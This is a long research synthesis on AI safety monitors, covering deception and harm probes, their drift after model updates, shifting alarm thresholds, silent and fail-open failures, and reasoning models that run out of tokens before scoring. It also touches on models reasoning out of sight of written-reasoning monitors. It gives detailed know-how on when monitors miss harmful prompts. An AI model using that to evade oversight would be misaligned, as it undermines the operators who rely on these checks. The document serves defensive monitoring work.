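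A probe can also do worse than chance on unfamiliar data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But one trained on a type of lie the paper calls expectation-inverted reached only about 0.28 on a collection of five other types of true and false statements, which means it ranked true and false statements in the wrong order more often than the right one. Reversing its output would have given about 0.72, but an operator without labelled examples couldn't know to reverse it. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the model's activations did contain the necessary information, but the narrower probes had learned something else.

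This suggests covering more kinds of deception in training, although *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends matching a probe to the kind an operator expects. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer. The best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, and choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because it depends on choosing probes after seeing their results. Experiments on artificial data suggest that an operator could get much of the gain by choosing in advance, but only if they know which type of deception to expect.

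### A robot with an obstructed view

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) changed what a robot sees, whereas the studies so far changed text. OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In a simulator, it completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks with a clear view and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the image. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

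On failed attempts with the obstructed view, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. The black rectangle was present throughout these attempts, so the probe could not have scored this well just by detecting it. A baseline that measured how much the robot's movements varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, about chance. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. The probe had learned something that carries over between disturbances, but Mahato and Ren could not rule out that it partly measured general image quality or how far the task had progressed. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures in 100 attempts, so it could not be used to test whether the probe detects failures.

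Even the high figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren also describe the result as separating failures in retrospect, not as predicting new ones.

The probe also issued frequent warnings when nobody had disturbed the robot's view. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, it averaged 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. These covered only 2.6% of the steps, but they would stop the robot more than three times per run on average if each warning stopped it. Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so the rate on new runs could well be higher.

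### Why Anthropic is working on such monitors

Despite these results, developers have a growing reason to read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explains that monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

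Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has therefore made monitoring activations a priority. Lindsey writes that the concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. Lindsey's argument that such monitors are needed is not evidence that they already work well on unfamiliar inputs.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

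The studies above took place in laboratories or on prepared test sets. A hospital alarm shows what can happen to a classifier in daily use, although it monitored patients rather than an AI system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The University of Michigan's hospital ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from the software company Epic Systems. The model calculates a risk score from patients' records and alerts staff when the score is high.

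In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported that there were too many. Its clinical AI committee decided to withdraw the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the false alarms to the pandemic's effect on the mix of patients. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of a virus. This is a concept shift, because the same measurements no longer indicated the same condition.

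*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using the same alert threshold throughout and including at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined, with weeks numbered from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
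|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which kept healthier patients away, and not from errors. If 3,525 patients without alerts had left and nothing else had changed, the alert rate would have been 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). That is roughly the rate after two weeks. Over the next week, the number of patients hardly changed but alerts rose by 31%, so by then the model was flagging a larger share of patients.

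The counts don't show whether the additional alerts were false. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave of the pandemic died or had to move to intensive care. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but they give no error rates either. The counts do show that the alerts created more work, with 43% more per day three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both studies, told Michigan Medicine in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

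The model also had a weakness that predated the pandemic. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that its accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. It had apparently learned to recognise the clinicians' suspicion, much as a deception probe can learn to recognise an instruction to lie. Finlayson and colleagues mention a similar case, a hip-fracture prediction program that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. A change in staff practices or equipment can therefore affect such a classifier even if the patients stay the same.

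Most changes in a hospital happen more slowly than a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. Nurses could easily overlook a decline of that size if it happened over years. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don't know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) built a model that marks patients unlike those it was developed on as "indeterminate" and gives them no risk prediction, so staff don't have to notice every unfamiliar case themselves.

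## Updates to the monitored model and drifting alarm thresholds

A monitor can stop working even if users keep sending the same kinds of prompts, because developers change the model it monitors. They release new versions, train the model further for a particular customer, or compress it to save memory. Each update changes the activations that a probe reads. The probe may then rank dangerous cases less reliably, or it may rank them as well as before while the old alarm threshold flags far more or far fewer cases.

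### Why a probe fits one version of a model

A linear probe computes the score w·x + b from an activation vector x, so only x's position along w matters. Suppose the average dangerous prompt differs from the average harmless one by a vector d, and w points the same way as d. If an update rotates d by an angle θ without changing its length, the gap between the two average scores is multiplied by cos θ. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the gap, and a 90° rotation leaves none, even though the two groups are still as far apart and a newly trained probe could separate them easily. An update can also shift all activations the same distance along w, which adds the same amount to every score. This preserves the ranking but moves some prompts across the threshold.

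In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured such rotations in four base models, which are trained only to continue text. For each base model, Tsatsos trained a probe to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied the probe unchanged to the developer's chat model built from that base, and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training the base model on text from a stronger model.

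The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that cos θ predicts. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to w, where it can't affect the score. The size of the rotation also did not predict the change in AUROC, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

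Probes do much worse when moved between separately trained models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and equally long activation vectors. Each model represents information in its own coordinates, so the hundredth number in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other's.

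Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem by describing each prompt through the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of anchor examples. Rotating the whole activation space leaves these angles unchanged. Probes that used the angles kept 85% to 99% of their AUROC above chance, depending on the task, when moved to a model they had never seen. They also degraded less than ordinary probes after further training of the same model. But they are not always reliable. On three model families outside the original pool, probes for unsafe replies had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.88. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for one trained on that model.

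### How often routine updates make a probe stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested activation monitors on the kinds of update that operators make routinely. The study used two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and four monitors, for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained each monitor's probe at six layers and on five random subsets of the training data, then froze it and applied it to the updated model.

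Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Duan trained adapters for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal data, and tested each one as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh LoRA update was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model (QLoRA).

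Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training subset counts as one cell. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 cells.

| Update | Cells | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
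| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The split makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve what a model does, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Adapters did almost exactly the same damage whether they were kept separate or merged into the model, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the operator runs the adapter.

The 2,520 cells come from only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each with six layers and five training subsets, so the evidence is less broad than it looks. The percentages also give every layer equal weight, whereas an operator would choose a layer that works well. But the gap between 2% and 43% is so wide that the main contrast still holds, at least for these two models.

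Some monitors were far more fragile than others. The next table pools all twelve updates.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

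Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace a fine detail of the text, such as the presence of a phone number, more easily than a broad property like harmfulness. In addition, two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model specifically on handling personal data. Yet safety training left the refusal monitor comparatively stable, so training a behaviour doesn't always degrade the monitor for it. The refusal monitor used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's probes, which may partly explain why Tsatsos found so little loss of AUROC after much heavier training.

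The high-stakes monitor lost almost 12 points of recall, although its median AUROC fell by only 0.014.

An operator with many monitors may not have time to retest all of them. Duan therefore trained a predictor on information available before the retest, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. Retesting the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did. Duan presents the predictor as a way to decide what to retest first, not as a replacement for retesting.

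### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells tested. Most of the information had therefore survived the updates, but the frozen probes were using the wrong direction to detect it.

One possible way to keep using an old probe after a model update doesn't require anyone to label which prompts are dangerous. The operator runs the same prompts through both models to get pairs of activations, x from the old model and x′ from the new one. They then fit a matrix A that makes Ax′ as close as possible to x across all pairs. The system multiplies each new activation by A before passing it to the old probe. This method does require activations from the old model.

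Duan tried this realignment on 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, but typical results were much better. Personal-data probes, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that x and x′ came from different prompts, realignment made the probes worse, which shows that matching prompts were essential.

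These results all concern ranking, so a probe can pass every one of Duan's tests even if its threshold no longer works as intended.

### How a threshold drifts while AUROC stays the same

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. If dangerous prompts score 3 points higher on average with the same spread, the threshold catches 75% of them.

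Now an update turns every score x into 0.5 + 1.2x. The ranking of prompts by score doesn't change, so the AUROC is the same. But a harmless prompt now raises an alarm if 0.5 + 1.2x exceeds 2.326, which means its old score was above 1.522. About 6.4% of harmless prompts had such a score. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would go from 10,000 false alarms a day to about 64,000.

An update can also move scores the other way. The last row of the table shows what happens if the update changes each score x to −0.5 + 0.8x.

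| Scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.5 + 1.2x | 0.983 | 6.4% | 93% |
| −0.5 + 0.8x | 0.983 | 0.02% | 30% |

In the middle row, the shift and the wider spread reinforce each other. Adding 0.5 alone would have raised the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and multiplying by 1.2 alone would have raised it to 2.6%. An update like this multiplies the false-positive rate more when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the same update would have raised the rate to 17%, which is 3.4 times the target instead of 6.4 times.

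*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), a paper on quantized models, tested two kinds of damage on artificial scores. Shifting all scores by the same amount left the AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUROC by up to 0.13. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. A new threshold therefore helps much more when the scores have shifted than when the probe has become worse at telling the cases apart.

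Tsatsos's probes show signs of the same drift. At their default threshold of zero, they flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts, even though their AUROC was nearly unchanged.

### Frozen thresholds on public model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this drift. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the model with a later public version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset. Because the outcome depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold, they repeated each measurement with 1,000 random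 splits of those prompts.

In this study, a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. Ten of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

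The table shows six of the cells. Shire and Kim calculated the change in the false-positive rate for each split and then averaged the results, so the figure for Mistral is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate, new relative to old | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
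| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 times | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 1.1 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Recall also rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the harm was extra false alarms, not missed attacks. The update in the last row is more worrying because it halved the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught, and the AUROC barely reflected the drop. This was the only such case, so the study can't establish how common the problem is.

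The counts also don't show which kinds of update are risky. Eight of the ten cells that failed closed came from a first group of nine, most of which replaced a base model with a chat model. In a second group of nine, mostly updates from one chat model or training stage to the next, only three cells failed either way. But Shire and Kim left out the chat models' usual prompt formatting in the first group and included it in the second, so they can't separate the effect of the update from that of the format. They also chose only the second group by a rule they had written down beforehand.

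A fine-tuning experiment by Shire and Kim gives better evidence about one cause. They trained Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety data, for the same number of steps. The error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers, was about 5.5 times as large after safety training as after general instruction training. Their tentative interpretation is that safety training moved the activations of harmless prompts slightly towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. The error was largest after just 25 steps, so an operator can't assume that a small update is harmless. However, each result comes from a single training run.

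Fine-tuning reduced AUROC by different amounts across studies. Duan found a median loss of 0.037 with LoRA. Shire and Kim found a loss of about 0.009 on their own fine-tuned models, and they cite average losses of 0.05 to 0.10 across layers from Bakker and Louizos's experiments. The three studies used different models, prompts and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain the difference.

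### Estimating the new false-positive rate without labels

The worked example above turns out to be a fair description of what real updates do. Shire and Kim took the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless scores before an update, and the corresponding values μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards. They then moved each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and calculated how many of the moved scores crossed the threshold. With μ₀ = 0, σ₀ = 1, μ₁ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 1.2, this is exactly the map 0.5 + 1.2x.

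They registered their predictions for the second group of updates before computing any test scores for that group. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, this two-moment model predicted the actual change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. Many of those cases were easy to match because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had, the two-moment model was within that factor 77% of the time, compared with 41% for a version that allowed the scores to shift but not their spread to change. The two-moment model explains the drift but doesn't forecast it, since it needs scores from the updated monitored model.

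An operator can use the same idea as a validity check after each update. They keep the harmless prompts that they used to set the threshold, run them through the new model, and compare the estimated false-positive rates. If T is the threshold and Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z, the estimated change is

Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀).

The check raises a warning if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, the ratio is 6.4% divided by 1%, or 6.4.

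Shire and Kim compared this estimate with three other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. The checks were a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria, a count of how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold on the new model, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Here "damaged" means that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

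| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases left alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule does badly because it tests for a loss of ranking, and there was hardly any. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a warning for almost half of the undamaged cases because it responds to differences anywhere in the distribution, including among low scores that will never come near the threshold.

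Counting works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain, so most operators could start with it. Both methods use only harmless prompts, so if an update lowered the scores of dangerous prompts and left the scores of harmless prompts unchanged, recall would fall and neither method would detect it. Detecting this also requires some labelled dangerous prompts.

### Setting the threshold again

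If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can use the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold. In the worked example, only 1% of harmless prompts now score above 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.326, or about 3.29. With this threshold, the false-positive rate returns to 1% and recall to 75%.

Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts on the nine cells in their first group. In every cell, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall didn't always recover completely, because real updates don't preserve the ranking perfectly. For the Mistral update in the table, recall was 35% with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

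The averages hide how much a single attempt can vary. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on about ten high-scoring prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the sample. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r in about 95% of cases, an operator needs roughly

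n = 4 / (r² × p)

harmless examples. For a rate of 1%, that means 1,600 examples for an error of up to 50%, 6,400 for 25% and 40,000 for 10%. For a rate of 0.1%, each number is ten times as large. Solving the formula for r shows that 1,000 examples give an error of about 63%, so a threshold meant to flag 1% might really flag anything from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Monitors for agents often have much less data than this, because a single example may be an entire task. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao judged the sample too small to support even a 10% false-positive rate and declined to set a threshold. The resulting rule would have raised no false alarms on the test data, which could easily have been mistaken for success.

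Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, recalibrates with every release. Berlin's team constantly retrains its detectors to keep up with new attacks, which changes their scores. Each release therefore uses a conversion table to translate the detector's raw scores into a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. A customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can then keep that setting across versions. In a test on credit card transactions, with about 60,000 harmless examples for calibration, the false-positive rates on new data were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets as low as 0.1%. The calibration and test data came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the rates would hold for customers whose traffic is different.

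That condition also matters for stored prompts, because a threshold set on one population of prompts may be wrong for another. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, even though the model had not changed.

Recent user traffic is an up-to-date source for resetting the threshold, but nobody has labelled it, so it contains an unknown share of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank within the traffic. It worked well when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold up, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

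### What realignment leaves undone

Shire and Kim also tested Duan's realignment by mapping the new activations back to the old ones and keeping the old probe and threshold. The AUROC stayed high enough to pass Duan's criteria in every case, but the false-positive rate often missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5. These results limit what an operator can conclude from the 111 repaired cells.

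The type of map affected how often this happened. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods on three groups of nine cases. With ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, the rate was off target in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, it was off target in 13.

This is consistent with Duan's finding. Shire and Kim could not test whether realignment restores a badly damaged probe, because none of their probes had lost enough AUROC to need it. Their results do show that when a probe is "repaired" in Duan's sense, it ranks cases well again but its old threshold may still be wrong. An operator who realigns a probe therefore has to measure its false-positive rate afterwards and, if necessary, choose a new threshold. If the AUROC never fell, a new threshold alone may be enough.

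The problem extends beyond linear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced their linear probes with small neural networks, seven of the nine cells in the first group still failed closed, compared with eight before, and choosing a new threshold helped just as much.

### Numerical differences between servers

A probe's scores can change slightly even when nobody updates the model. Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On graphics processors, the order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the processor handles together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

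In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether changing the batch size or number format changes a probe's decisions. The study used three open models and 768 probes, which judged whether film reviews were positive or whether text messages were spam. Khatri compared each probe's decisions on the same examples, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats.

For probes that read only the prompt, 0.076% of decisions changed. With float32, the most precise format, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 decisions.

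Probes that read the model's reply were less stable. By the twentieth token of the reply, 2.8% of their decisions changed. Rounding errors mostly caused these changes indirectly, by altering the reply. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led to a different twentieth token in about a quarter of replies. Where the recorded tokens matched, only 0.15% of the probes' decisions changed, compared with 12.9% where they differed. Many of those changes may not be errors, because the probe was judging a different text.

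These changes were about equally common in both directions, and the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0005. Unlike a model update, the numerical noise did not push the scores to one side of the threshold. It matters more when someone wants to reproduce a particular alarm, because running the prompt again may produce a different reply and decision. Khatri suggests either processing the generated text again under fixed settings before applying the probe, or using software whose results don't depend on the batch size.

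Safety monitors may be more sensitive than these results suggest. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, which leaves few examples close to the threshold. Khatri expects larger effects for safety probes that have low false-positive rates and classify harder cases, and notes that commercial services often use much larger batches.

One combination of model and format failed completely. When Khatri ran Gemma 3 in float16, another 16-bit format, the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. From the middle layers onwards, every activation became an invalid, non-numeric value. Khatri excluded these runs and advises operators to detect such configurations and refuse to use them.

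## Monitors that fail without a visible sign

When Khatri ran Gemma 3 in float16, the model's activations turned into invalid values, and no probe could have read anything from them. A probe might also have failed silently, meaning that it would have lost its ability to detect anything but produced no error, alarm or other visible sign. By the usual rules of computer arithmetic, an invalid value is never greater than a number, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when its score exceeds a threshold would never raise one.

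Monitors fail silently in three main ways. A monitor may give a dangerous case a confident but wrong score. It may return no score, which the software around it may treat as "safe". Or it may be disconnected, so that it receives no data or its alarms reach no one.

### Why a missed danger leaves no trace

When a monitor misses a danger, it leaves no record of the miss unless harm follows and someone traces it back to the monitor. False alarms are easier to notice because each one leaves a record and someone has to deal with it. The nurses in Michigan noticed within weeks that there were too many sepsis alerts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%. The drop produces no error signal until someone supplies the correct labels, which rarely happens in real time,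 so a periodic evaluation may find the problem only after days or weeks.

Many operators review the alarms, but this measures only the monitor's precision, not its recall. To find misses, they would have to review requests that raised no alarm. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day, one of them dangerous on average, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one miss.

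The number of alarms doesn't help much either. This monitor raises about 101 alarms a day, 100 of them false. If it lost all ability to recognise danger but kept its false-positive rate, it would raise about 100. The daily count varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a drop of one would not be noticeable.

A monitor with almost no false alarms is just as hard to judge. If dangerous cases come up once a month on average and the monitor catches 90% of them, there is a 41% chance of no alarms in a given month and a 7% chance of none in three months. Three months can therefore pass before the lack of alarms suggests that the monitor has failed.

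*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a check would have revealed if someone had installed it. A concept shift is the first kind for an operator who sees only the inputs. Bajaj also classified 36 public incidents involving automated systems and counted 53% as silent. This is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because some of Bajaj's categories count as silent by definition, and failures that never came to light can't be in the sample.

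### Confident scores that are wrong

An operator without labels might instead watch a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the answer it chooses. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how confidence behaves when a classifier fails. They trained simple linear classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, their term for the activations of two Qwen models. They then disturbed the embeddings of 2,000 test comments with artificial noise, as a stand-in for model updates, and left the classifiers unchanged.

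The AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the classifier's errors, 72% had confidence above 0.8, and its predictions with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

A linear classifier can remain confident when noise makes it wrong, because its confidence depends only on how far the score is from zero. Suppose a toxic comment has a score of +3, which the sigmoid function turns into a 95% probability that it is toxic. If noise moves the score to −3, the classifier gives a 95% probability that the comment is harmless.

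The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often real updates break a classifier. Sahoo and colleagues describe their critical noise level, 0.02, as a rotation of about 1°, but it is about 31°. Independent noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, and the embedding has a length of 1. They also report near-chance results after moving every embedding by the same small vector, which is hard to explain because a common shift should leave the ranking almost intact.

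Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Duan and, separately, Shire and Kim tested real updates and usually found much smaller drops in AUROC, which supports that caution.

The failure was also easier to notice than the paper suggests. Across 2,000 comments, a drop of 0.12 in mean confidence is far too large to be chance, so an operator who had stored the earlier average could see that something had changed. But they could not tell from the average that the classifier was no better than guessing, or even whether it had become worse or the comments had become harder to judge.

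### Missing scores that count as safe

Engineers who build dependable systems distinguish a content failure, in which a component gives a wrong answer, from an omission failure, in which it gives none. Omissions are usually easier to handle, because other software can detect that an answer is missing. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes safety wrappers that try to turn content failures into omission failures by withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. For example, if a classifier gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong and the wrapper withholds 12 answers, 8 of them wrong, then 2 wrong answers still get through.

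This works only if the rest of the system treats a missing answer as a reason for caution. According to Microsoft's documentation as of November 2025, the content filter in its Azure AI service instead lets a request through unfiltered if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply carries the code 200, which web software uses for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in one field. A customer whose program doesn't read that field would see an ordinary answer. Engineers call this design failing open. A service that failed closed would block the reply, so every fault in the filter would interrupt its customers' work.

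Leong found a less obvious source of missing scores in reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they write a visible answer. To save money, operators often limit how many tokens a model may generate. The hidden reasoning counts towards that limit, so a model can reach it before writing any of the visible answer.

Leong asked three such models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, with a single number from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score for any prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores, which separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

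For o3, Leong also measured how the share of valid scores depends on the limit. The share followed an S-shaped curve,

share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀))),

where T is the token limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half of the prompts get a valid score, and k sets how steep the curve is.

| Prompts | Limit for 50% valid scores | Limit for 90% valid scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 46 tokens | 59 tokens |
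| Harmful, with an added suffix | 117 tokens | 164 tokens |

Because of the gap between the rows, even a careful operator could choose a limit that leaves most harmful prompts without a valid score. If they tried a limit of 80 tokens on ordinary traffic, nearly all of it harmless, more than 99% of the prompts would get a valid score by the fitted curve, and the setting would look safe. At that limit, only 13% of the harmful prompts in Leong's test got one.

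These figures don't show that harmfulness itself makes o3 reason for longer, because the harmful prompts were also longer and each ended in a suffix, a string of odd characters that an automated search had produced to fool a different classifier. Leong did not separate the effects of content, length and suffix. The curves come from one model, and other models will need different limits. Leong used one set of instructions and ran at most 20 prompts of each kind once at each limit. Leong added the measurements above 80 tokens after the first set produced almost no valid scores for harmful prompts.

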